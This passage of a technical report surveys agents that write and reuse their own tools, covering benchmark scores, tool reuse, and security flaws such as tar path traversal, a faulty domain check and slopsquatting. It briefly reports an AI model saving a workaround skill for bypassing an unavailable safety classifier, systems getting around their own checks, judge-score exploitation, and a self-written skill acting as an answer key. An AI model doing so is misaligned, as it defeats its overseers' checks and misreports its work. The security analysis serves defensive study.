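The objection is weaker in one respect for agents that make their own tools, because models themselves write tests that contradict the description, without a researcher planting the contradiction. GPT-4o often wrote wrong tests on HumanEval. But an agent that controls its tests can correct a wrong one, which ImpossibleBench forbade. It is unknown whether agents usually make that correction honestly.

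None of the rates in this section comes from agents that write a small tool, test it and keep it. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the CUDA Engineer show that systems that write and keep their own code can get around their checks, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. Tam and colleagues' training run provides some direct evidence about tools, but the model in that run exploited a judge's ratings rather than a test.

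It is also unclear how often agents save a shortcut for later use. Anthropic recorded one instance during internal use of a near-final version of Fable 5.1. When a safety classifier that approves commands was unavailable, the model wrote a workaround for future outages and saved it as a skill. An agent could likewise save a tool that passes its tests without doing the job.

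## Whether the finished tools work and are reused

Passing an agent's own tests is weak evidence that a tool works. Researchers therefore judge finished tools by running tests that the agent never saw, or by checking whether agents solve more tasks with the tools. Tool-Genesis, the benchmark that Xia and colleagues released in March 2026, uses both methods.

### What Tool-Genesis measured

Xia and colleagues collected MCP servers from public directories and code repositories in August and September 2025. They dropped servers that wouldn't start, needed outside credentials or closely resembled another server, which left 86 servers with 508 tools. A model under test reads a description of what is needed and writes a whole server, including the signatures and the code. The original server serves as the reference. Xia and colleagues measure the result at four levels:

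- whether the server starts, in three attempts, and lists its tools in the required format
- how closely its signatures match those of the reference
- how closely its outputs match the reference outputs on 9,441 unit tests, with a stricter score that includes boundary cases and invalid inputs
- how well a fixed agent, built on a small Qwen3 model, completes 2,150 tasks with the new tools, relative to its results with the reference tools

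Each model wrote servers in two ways. Without feedback, it produced everything in one pass. With feedback, it worked as an agent for up to ten steps and could run its code and see the errors. All scores in the table are out of 1.

| Model | Feedback | Server starts | Signatures match | Ordinary tests | Strict tests | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | no | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
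| GPT-5.1 | yes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2 | no | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Kimi K2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

These figures come from the paper's main results table, but the text gives different ones for some models. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's strict score with feedback is 0.726 in the text and 0.255 in the table. The table's caption describes its metrics as updated, so the text may date from an earlier version.

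Feedback seems to have helped mainly by getting servers to start. Dividing the strict score by the share of successful starts gives a rough score for the servers that ran. This score is 0.26 both with and without feedback for Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.24 and 0.23 for Kimi K2. GPT-5.1 improved a little more, from 0.21 to 0.26. Error messages reveal crashes but not wrong answers. The comparison is rough because the servers that start without feedback are probably the simpler ones.

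### How to read the scores

The unit-test scores measure how similar a tool's output is to the reference output, although the paper's main text describes them as the share of tools that pass. The appendix defines each test's score as the average of two similarities. One compares the names and arrangement of the fields. The other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

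Suppose the reference tool returns `{"working_days": 10}`. A tool that returns `{"working_days": 11}` is wrong but would score close to 1, because its output has the same field and nearly the same text. A correct tool that returns `{"days": 10}` would get no credit for structure. So GPT-5.1's score of 0.42 doesn't mean its tools passed 42% of the tests.

The tests also come from the reference tools. Each test calls a tool by name with particular arguments, but the models invent their own names and parameters. If the reference has separate tools for searching and for viewing details, a model could reasonably combine them into one, and the reference's tests would then fail. Some of the lost marks must come from differences in design, though the published scores don't show how many.

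The task score depends less on names, because the agent reads whatever signatures it receives. A language model judges each attempt on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper gives this formula for each task:

task score = (1 − score with reference tools) / (1 − score with new tools)

If the agent scores 0.8 with the reference tools and 0.6 with the new ones, the result is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The formula as printed gives zero whenever the agent scores perfectly with the reference tools, however good the new tools are. Either the paper misprints the formula or the averages are hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's 0.60 does not mean that the agent solved 60% of the tasks in either case.

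All the models in the table date from 2025. Current models write better code and would probably score higher, but they could still lose marks for writing a sensible interface that differs from the reference.

### Whether tools help agents solve tasks

On ToolMaker's own benchmark, 12 of its 15 tools passed every hidden test. The task was easier in some respects because a person had supplied each signature and scientists had already published the underlying code. With only 15 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 52% to 96%. The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent gets more done with the tools.

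Lu and colleagues measured this for their system, Test-Time Tool Evolution, which started with an empty library. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo on three sets of scientific questions.

| Method | SciBench | SciEval | SciEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| Throwaway code | 31% | 21% | 36% |
| CREATOR | 27% | 22% | 49% |
| KTCE | 37% | 24% | 55% |
| CheMatAgent | 34% | 23% | 56% |
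| Test-Time Tool Evolution | 45% | 30% | 62% |

The SciEvo result is the least convincing, because Lu and colleagues built that benchmark's tool collection with the system they were testing and kept only functions that had contributed to correct answers. The system also leads on SciBench and SciEval, which come from other researchers, but it makes more model calls than the simpler methods. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but don't report how the simpler methods would perform with the same amount.

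*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a software engineering agent that starts with only a command line and extends its own tools and surrounding code while it works on a problem. The agent outperformed the best manually designed agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. This is evidence that an agent can work without a hand-built toolkit, at least for programming, where a command line already gives it access to many existing programs.

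### The same five tools in two runs

All of these comparisons depend on the experiment giving a similar result when repeated. Al Hamidi and colleagues checked this for Dynamic-SAGE, the video agent with five synthesised tools. They compared it with a version that had only the six original functions. Both versions used GPT-4o and answered the same 1,283 questions twice, with no change to their prompts, tools or settings between runs.

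| | Original functions only | With the five synthesised tools | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 60.80% | 68.12% | +7.33 | +4.83 to +9.90 |
| Run 2 | 65.55% | 61.50% | −4.05 | −6.39 to −1.79 |

The runs support opposite conclusions, even though each result is statistically significant by itself. The usual confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it doesn't account for differences between runs. Al Hamidi and colleagues found the reversal in all 11 groups of questions they examined, and with each of four models as the judge.

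Something probably affected many answers at once, because independent random changes in individual answers are unlikely to explain the difference between the runs. Without the new tools, about 267 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the number of right answers would usually have changed by at most 33, but it changed by 61. With the tools, about 301 answers changed, and the number of right answers changed by 85. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model, and web search results change over time, but Al Hamidi and colleagues could not identify the cause.

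With the tools, the agent made 27% fewer calls in the first run and 22% fewer in the second. However, the total number of calls to the original functions, including those made inside the synthesised tools, rose by 32% in the first run and barely changed in the second. The agent was 3.5 seconds faster per question in the first run and 21.3 seconds slower in the second, so making fewer calls itself did not reliably save time.

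The difference between the runs was 11.4 points, which is larger than Lu and colleagues' lead over the next-best system on any of their three benchmarks, and larger than the six points that separated VADAR from a version that wrote every program from scratch. Lu and colleagues' results and VADAR's may be more stable than Dynamic-SAGE's, but a single run can't establish that. Researchers would have to repeat the whole comparison several times and treat each run as one observation. Al Hamidi and colleagues studied one system in two runs, which is enough to show that a significant gain can reverse, but not how often this happens or whether the five tools help.

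### How a library stores, merges and discards tools

Even a good tool is useful only if the agent finds it when it needs it. Test-Time Tool Evolution searches by meaning, using embeddings of the tools' descriptions. It compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In plain pseudocode, Lu and colleagues' rules are:

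```
for each step of the problem:
    find the 3 tools whose descriptions best match the step
    if the best match is similar enough:
        use that tool and add 1 to its use count
    else:
        write a new tool and check it
        if it passes:
            split it into small functions
            for each small function:
                if it is less than 0.8 similar to every stored function:
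                    store it with a use count of 1
                else:
                    discard it
                    add 1 to the use count of the closest match

if the library holds more than 500 functions:
    delete those with low use counts
```

Searching the tool library separately for each step works better than searching it with the whole question. With 100 tools in the library and a small Qwen model, this raised accuracy from 31.3% to 36.4%.

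The rule against duplicates compares how two functions look, not what they return. The two versions of `count_working_days` differ by a single character, `<=` instead of `<`, so the system would probably treat them as the same function. If the wrong version arrived first, the system would discard the correct one and add one to the wrong version's use count. That count rises whenever the agent selects a tool, whether or not the tool's answer is correct, so the system can delete a correct tool for a rare task while keeping a faulty one that matches many requests.

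Large collections need more than a rule against duplicates. *ToolLibGen* (2025) describes a system that writes tools from solved questions and then merges them. For mathematics, it turned 103,000 questions into 175,000 tools and merged those into 8,900. The merging works like this:

1. A model sorts a sample of 1,000 tools into a tree of topics up to four levels deep, for example from physics down to kinematics.
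2. It places the remaining tools in the lowest-level topics, adding or combining topics as needed.
3. For each topic, a coding agent plans and writes a smaller set of general tools that cover what the old ones did.
4. A reviewing agent has another model answer the original questions with the merged tools. It reports any failures to the coding agent, which revises the code.

The table gives accuracy on questions from a different benchmark, averaged over science, mathematics and medicine.

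| Model answering the questions | No tools | Unmerged tools | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 57.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 54.0% | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.8% | 54.2% | 56.3% |

The unmerged collection gave GPT-4.1 almost no benefit. Many of its tools had similar names and descriptions but did different things. For example, a tool for quadratic equations and one for trigonometric equations might both be called `get_root`. As the collection grew, the search found the right tool less often, whereas accuracy stayed high with the merged library.

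Merging helped all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the gains are smaller than the difference between the Dynamic-SAGE runs. GPT-5 wrote the tools and was stronger than any of the models that used them, so part of the benefit may come from GPT-5's knowledge rather than the library itself. A model may also find a tool but not use it well. In a sample of 50 wrong answers from GPT-4.1, the most common problem was that the model relied on its own reasoning instead of the tool's output.

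A bug in merged code also affects more tools. If 20 narrow tools all call one merged function for date calculations, instead of each containing its own, a bug in that function affects all 20 rather than just one. The reviewing agent would catch the bug only if one of the original questions triggered it.

### How errors compound

Agents often use several tools in a row, and the final answer is usually wrong if any of them returns a wrong result. If each of *n* tools is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the chain is right with probability *q*ⁿ. A chain of five tools that are each right 90% of the time is right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

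| Each tool is right | 3 tools | 5 tools | 10 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 59% | 42% | 17% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The 84% row matches the earlier example of a library whose tools had passed fairly weak tests. For a chain of five tools to be right 90% of the time, each tool must be right about 98% of the time.

The formula is too pessimistic if the tools tend to fail on the same inputs, because then one bad input accounts for several failures. If all five failed on exactly the same 10% of inputs, the chain would still be right 90% of the time. An agent may also notice an implausible result and try something else. But a tool that is wrong for one kind of input will be wrong every time that kind of input occurs, so rerunning the chain won't help.

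Errors can also compound inside a library when stored functions call one another, as Voyager's do. If a new function calls four stored functions that are each right 90% of the time, it can be right only about 66% of the time even if its own code is perfect.

### Whether agents reuse their tools

The case for a library depends on agents reusing its tools. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) tested whether this happens in two systems that solve mathematics problems. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs, which a program called Isabelle checks. Its tools are lemmas, smaller proved statements that a longer proof can use. TroVE writes Python functions.

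LEGO-Prover produced more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them were supplied to the model for its successful proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in more. Even when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched only for the lemmas' names, they found six that occurred in a second solution. Isabelle had checked the lemmas, so faulty tools can't explain the lack of reuse.

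TroVE's final libraries contained 15 functions after 3,201 questions. Two of them, which test whether a number is prime or a perfect square, accounted for all three reuses in correct solutions. In the cost example at the start of this report, a tool had to be used 20 times to recover its cost.

The TroVE and LEGO-Prover papers both reported better accuracy than their baselines. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues turned off TroVE's ability to reuse functions but still let it generate 15 solutions per question and choose the most common answer. Accuracy rose in three of the four areas of mathematics they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory. They concluded that TroVE's gains came from generating many solutions and choosing among them. When they stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing lemmas between problems, it solved only one fewer problem, though this test covered just 12 problems.

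Lemmas could also help indirectly if the model adapts them instead of copying them. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, looked for this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. The models copied or adapted lemmas in individual proofs, but retrieved lemmas were no more likely to resemble parts of two different proofs than lemmas the system had never shown the model. The lemmas appear to have been too specific to help with a second problem.

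The 2025 study also compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that prompts the model directly for a proof. LEGO-Prover used about six times as much computation per attempt with GPT-4o and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the share of problems each method solved with the same number of attempts, and with about the same total computation, which meant fewer attempts for LEGO-Prover.

| Model and share of the test set | Simple method | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal computation |
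|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all problems | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% of problems | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% of problems | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover's advantage with GPT-4o and o3-mini disappeared once the computation was equal, and with GPT-4o mini it performed worse even before that adjustment. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that extra computation may also explain gains in other systems, including DynaSaur, whose developers had reported little direct reuse. They knew of no other study of libraries written by language models that controlled for computation.

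Lu and colleagues report much more reuse. On SciEvo, 66% of their system's tools had at least five uses and 41% had at least ten. On SciBench, which they didn't build, the shares were 40% and 21%. Their headline figure, that 99% of tools on SciEvo were reused, is less meaningful because it counts any tool with at least one recorded use. The system also deletes rarely used tools when the library is full, which would raise all these percentages if they cover only the tools that remained.

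The results were weaker when the system started with a materials science library and had to write new tools for another field. Only 24% of the new chemistry tools and 32% of the new physics tools had any recorded use, and 1% in each field had ten or more recorded uses.

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Scientific calculations often need the same unit conversions and formulas, so a stored function can be reused often. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the mathematics questions they gave TroVE were too varied, and that standard Python packages already covered what the questions had in common. Cai and colleagues' tools had the best conditions for reuse, because each one handled a series of requests of the same type.

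### Skills that agents write for themselves

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, which are folders of instructions and optional scripts that many current products use instead of single functions. Its 87 tasks cover areas such as science, finance and software engineering. Skills that people had selected for each task raised the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and agent software from 33.9% to 50.5%.

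For three of those combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote skills for that kind of work; they had told it not to solve the task. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Skills chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
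| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with none. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports a much smaller loss on an earlier version of the benchmark, averaging 1.3 points over seven combinations.

Li and colleagues read some of the runs to find out why the scores were lower. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. The agents failed to reuse the skills in those runs, but that doesn't explain the lower scores, since an agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one that has none. Missing runs could account for at most about one point of the loss for Codex and three for Gemini CLI. Variation between runs may explain some of the rest.

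In one task with Claude Code, writing the skill used up the run before the agent produced an answer. In another, the agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. Its skill listed the coordinates as millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both attempts, the agent ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task may have been ambiguous.

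The skill that succeeded most clearly would also have been little use for another task, because it worked as an answer key. The agent had written it in the same environment where the task was graded, and it listed the exact components to fix and the identifiers that the tests checked for.

In the experiment, Li and colleagues required agents to write a skill before they had solved the task. They did not test letting agents solve a task first and then save the steps that had worked as a skill.

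## Security flaws in tools that agents write

A tool can pass hidden tests and serve many tasks but still be dangerous. Functional tests check what a tool does with ordinary input, while its security depends on how it handles input designed to cause harm. People who ask for a tool rarely specify how it should handle such input. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) recommends both functional and security tests, because a functional test may never trigger the risky behaviour and a model that concentrates on security may remove something the user needed.

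An attacker could do little with `count_working_days`. Tools that write files, run commands, fetch web pages or handle personal data are much riskier.

### An archive that writes outside its folder

Suppose a user wants to unpack a tar archive, which is a single file that contains many others. The agent might write this tool and keep it:

```python
import tarfile

def extract_archive(archive, folder):
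    """Unpack a tar archive into the given folder."""
    with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
        tar.extractall(folder)
```

A file's name in the archive can include folders, as in `photos/cat.jpg`. In a file path, `..` means the folder above. Anyone can create an archive that contains a file named `../notes.txt`, and versions of Python before 3.14 write that file next to the chosen folder by default, instead of inside it. With more `..` steps, the file could end up anywhere the agent has permission to write. It could replace a configuration file or another of the agent's tools. Security researchers call this path traversal.

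An ordinary test would miss the problem, but a test with a crafted archive would find it:

```python
import io

def make_archive(path, name):
    """Create an archive that holds one file with this name."""
    with tarfile.open(path, "w") as tar:
        info = tarfile.TarInfo(name)
        info.size = 5
        tar.addfile(info, io.BytesIO(b"hello"))

def test_ordinary_archive(tmp_path):
    out = tmp_path / "out"
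    out.mkdir()
    make_archive(tmp_path / "a.tar", "notes.txt")
    extract_archive(tmp_path / "a.tar", out)
    assert (out / "notes.txt").read_text() == "hello"

def test_crafted_archive(tmp_path):
    out = tmp_path / "out"
    out.mkdir()
    make_archive(tmp_path / "a.tar", "../notes.txt")
    try:
        extract_archive(tmp_path / "a.tar", out)
    except Exception:
        pass    # refusing with an error is fine
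    assert not (tmp_path / "notes.txt").exists()
```

On an older version of Python, the tool passes `test_ordinary_archive` and fails `test_crafted_archive`. The ordinary test alone runs every line of the tool, so coverage is 100% despite the flaw. Mutation testing wouldn't reveal the flaw either, because it alters existing lines and the flaw is a missing line. A developer needs both tests, since a function that did nothing would pass `test_crafted_archive`.

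The missing check works out where each file would go and stops if that is outside the folder:

```python
from pathlib import Path

def extract_archive(archive, folder):
    """Unpack a tar archive into the given folder."""
    root = Path(folder).resolve()
    with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
        for member in tar.getmembers():
            target = (root / member.name).resolve()
            if not target.is_relative_to(root):
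                raise ValueError("unsafe path: " + member.name)
        tar.extractall(root)
```

This version passes both tests but is still vulnerable. An archive can contain a link to a folder elsewhere on the computer, followed by a file whose path goes through that link. The link doesn't exist yet when the check runs, so the path looks harmless. Python's filter, `tar.extractall(folder, filter="data")`, is designed to block both attacks. It became the default in Python 3.14, so a tool that doesn't set the filter itself can be safe on a computer with that version but unsafe on one with an older version.

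Shell commands have a similar problem. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair code that built a command from outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call. The repair passed because the tests contained only harmless inputs. In 1,030 runs, Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 cases in which code passed its functional checks but had a security flaw of some kind. All the runs used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model.

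### A harmless first task and a risky follow-up

An agent that writes throwaway code can often see the input the code will handle, but a tool it stores may later receive input from a stranger. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They call harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself "misevolution", and two of their experiments concern tools.

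In one experiment, agents received 25 pairs of tasks, each aimed at a different type of vulnerability. The first task in a pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for example to unpack an archive. The agent could reuse its stored tool for the second task, which was similar but potentially dangerous. For example, the archive contained a file named `../etc/passwd`. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the record of the second task and judged whether the agent had acted safely. If not, it decided whether the stored tool was flawed or the agent had used a sound tool unsafely, usually by leaving out a check.

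| Model | Unsafe follow-up tasks | Because of a flawed tool | Because of unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

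GPT-4o had the worst rate of the eight models, at exactly 76%, but the paper's introduction gives the rate as "over 76% of cases" for agents built on leading models.

Nearly half of the unsafe outcomes involved a sound tool, so even a perfect security test of each tool would have missed them.

These rates are rough. With 25 tasks, a result of 68% is compatible with a true rate of about 48% to 83%, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by only five tasks. The rates come from one judge's reading of the records, not from successful attacks, and the judge was one of the models under test. The agents were promised rewards in their instructions for creating helpful tools and solving the task, with no mention of security. Shao and colleagues didn't compare these agents with ones that wrote new code for each follow-up task, so it is unclear how much of the risk came from keeping the tools.

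*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeats the experiment with 11 newer models. Unsafe rates ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, with an average of 43%. However, this version counted unsafe outcomes only when the agent reused a stored tool. It would not count an agent that ignored its tool and wrote unsafe new code, so the lower average doesn't prove that newer models are safer. The report also gives a rate of zero for agents that couldn't store tools, but this definition guarantees that result.

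### Tools that outgrow their purpose

Some tools in the misevolution study were flawed from the start. One agent wrote a function to check whether a web address belongs to a given domain, using this test:

```python
netloc.endswith(domain)
```

Here `netloc` is the part of the address that names the site. The test correctly accepts `shop.example.com` for the domain `example.com` and rejects `other.org`. But it also accepts `malicious_example.com`, which ends with the same letters and could belong to anyone. When the follow-up task involved such an address, the agent reused the function and treated the site as trusted. A correct test would accept only the domain itself or a name that ends with a dot followed by the domain.

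Other tools were adequate when the agent wrote them but became unsafe in a new setting. Shao and colleagues illustrated this with five hand-made cases, separate from the 25 pairs. In one, an agent built on GPT-4.1 had to remove personal details from a customer database. It wrote a tool that looked for columns such as names and phone numbers, as the user had asked.

The agent then received a table of medical records to prepare for a commercial team. It reused the tool, which removed the names and phone numbers but left other columns, including age and postal code. Someone could combine these to identify a patient. The request encouraged this mistake by mentioning a tight deadline and asking the agent to use existing data-processing capabilities. No test based on the customer database would have caught the problem, because the tool did what that task required.

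In another case, an agent wrote a tool called `sync_directories` that made two folders identical, then reused it to update one settings file on a live system. According to Shao and colleagues, this would have deleted every other settings file in the folder. The tool did what its name suggests, but the second task only required copying one file.

### How often working code is insecure

The judge in the misevolution study only read records, but researchers can also test the code by attacking it. In October 2026, Wu, Ge and colleagues did this with six recent models in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one. The agent had to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, which made 450 tasks. The instructions covered only what the software should do. Some hidden tests checked whether the code worked, and others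 repeated a known attack against the running program.

Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the code worked, depending on the model. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1% of tasks. Wu and colleagues also repeated the tasks with four models, adding a sentence that asked for secure code. The table shows the share of working code that was still open to the attack, calculated from their results.

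| Model | Code that worked | Worked and resisted the attack | Working code that was vulnerable | The same, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% | 73% |

The reminder helped three of the models a lot, so they could avoid some vulnerabilities they otherwise left in. But about half or more of their working code was still vulnerable.

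*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), an earlier benchmark, similarly reports that over 70% of the functionally correct code written by agents had exploitable vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues chose places where human programmers had already made a security mistake. Many ordinary tools contain no such place, so neither figure can be applied to all model-written tools.

Wu and colleagues' agents also ran their own tests, which could miss the same flaws. In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a file that imports data from uploaded archives containing YAML, a common text format for settings. It fixed a problem with damaged archives and ended with 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had used a YAML reader that, by default, creates objects of any Java class named in the uploaded text, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable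 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the reader's safe mode and passed all the tests.

The type of vulnerability made a large difference:

| Type of vulnerability | Tasks where the code worked and resisted the attack, all six models |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| File paths | 24.3% |
| Injected commands or code | 23.9% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Requests to forbidden network addresses | 2.4% |
| Revealing private information | 0.7% |

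Wu and colleagues argue that careful programming already includes some protections, such as checking that an index is within a list. Other protections depend on a policy that the instructions don't state, such as who may see which data. The medical records case fits this explanation, because the code gave no clue that age and postal code were sensitive there. Even with the reminder, results for private information and forbidden addresses stayed among the lowest. This is worrying because many of the tools agents write fetch web pages or handle private data.

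Every model did at least as well on security when it rebuilt a large part of a project as when it filled in single functions. With single functions, the surrounding code may have led agents to repeat the original design, including its flaw.

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) found that even tools that agents write to block unsafe actions can contain vulnerabilities.

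### Copying a flaw from an older tool

Agents often look at existing code before they write more, as Voyager does with its stored programs. If that code has a security flaw, the agent may repeat it in the new code.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same task next to secure or insecure code. In one experiment, an agent wrote a web service in a project that already contained up to five others, none of which it needed for the task. Compared with a project containing no other services, insecure ones lowered the share of results that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

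The effect was much larger when agents had to complete a missing piece of a real C or C++ project. Sun and colleagues edited similar code elsewhere in the project so that it either included or lacked a safety check. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure results averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

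When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code from these projects, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar code elsewhere as the reason in 76.5% of cases.

Nobody has run this experiment on a library of tools written by agents. The larger result comes from only 20 pairs of tasks and from memory errors, which ordinary Python code mostly avoids. The effect might be closer to the 3.4 points when an agent writes a tool unrelated to the stored ones. But agents often retrieve a stored tool because it resembles the one they need, and the effect could then be stronger. In the web services, an instruction to follow the existing style doubled the harm for GLM-5.3, from 4.5 to 9.0 points.

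### Malicious code in popular projects

ToolMaker and Alita build tools from published code, which saves work but gives attackers a way to get malicious code into those tools. In their other tool experiment, Shao and colleagues tested whether agents would notice malicious code in a project before turning the project into a tool.

The researchers took eight popular projects from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and had a model hide harmful code in them, disguised as ordinary features such as logging or error handling. This produced 371 samples. An agent received each altered project as one long text, with instructions to package it as an MCP tool.

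Qwen3-235B refused most often, but only in 27 of the 371 cases (7.28%). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused once. Shao and colleagues say in their introduction that agents fail nearly 93% of the time, but that is the best model's figure, and the average for the six models was about 97%. They therefore understate this problem, although they overstate the other result when they give it as "over 76%".

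The agent's instructions were to read mainly the README, the file that describes a project, and to use the code only for reference, which made the malicious code easier to miss. A developer who gave an agent the same instructions would run the same risk, but the result doesn't show how well the models could have found the malicious code if they had looked for it. When Shao and colleagues added a warning about unsafe projects, two of the models refused much more often.

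*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also reports a repeat of this experiment. Without a warning, the 11 newer models went ahead with between 82% and 95% of the malicious projects. GPT-5.2 went ahead with 83.7%. These rates are a small improvement at best. A tool made from such a project could keep running the attacker's code in later tasks.

### Packages that don't exist

An agent can also bring in malicious code by getting a package's name wrong. Packages are collections of code that other people have written, and most Python tools import them. The command `pip install` fetches them from PyPI, a public registry where anyone with an email address can publish. JavaScript has a similar registry, npm.

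Language models sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the agent gets an error. But in an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker asks models for code, collects the names of nonexistent packages from it and publishes malicious packages under those names. When an agent later writes a tool that needs one of these packages, the installation succeeds, and the attacker's code can run during installation, before the agent has tested the tool. If the package also does what its name suggests, the tool may pass every test.

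In a study for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent the names of software packages. They had 16 models, released in 2023 and 2024, write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models didn't exist. They counted 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same requests as the earlier study. In the November 2026 version of the paper, invented names made up between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the others. The lowest rate was almost the same as the 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier study, so the leading models had hardly improved.

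All five models generated the same 104 nonexistent package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of these names differed from a real package's name by one character, which makes them easy to overlook.

Attackers don't seem to register many of the package names that models invent. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had appeared in a registry within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered others to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware, which the registries had since removed.

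Churilov's earlier versions gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package. For example, `import yaml` uses a package called PyYAML. Agents often install whatever is missing, so if Python reports that it has no module with a certain name, an agent may run `pip install` with that name and get a different package, even though its original code was correct.

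Churilov tested models that answered from memory. Agents that can look up a package before using it may invent fewer names, but checking that a package exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small local models already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or imitations of real ones. An agent that only checked for existence would have accepted them all. Some of the requests in that study were designed to draw out false names, so the share could be different in ordinary use.

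## What changes when an agent can add to its own abilities

An operator who gives an agent a fixed list of tools approves a known set of actions. If one tool reads reports and another contacts a translation service, the agent can do those two things, in any order, and nothing else. Once the agent can write and run its own functions, it is limited only by the permissions of the process (the running program) that executes them.

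### What an approved list controls

Suppose the operator wrote both tools carefully. The one that reads reports refuses to open files outside a certain folder, and the one that translates contacts only one address. Because users often ask for translated reports, the agent combines the two steps in a tool of its own:

```python
from pathlib import Path
import requests

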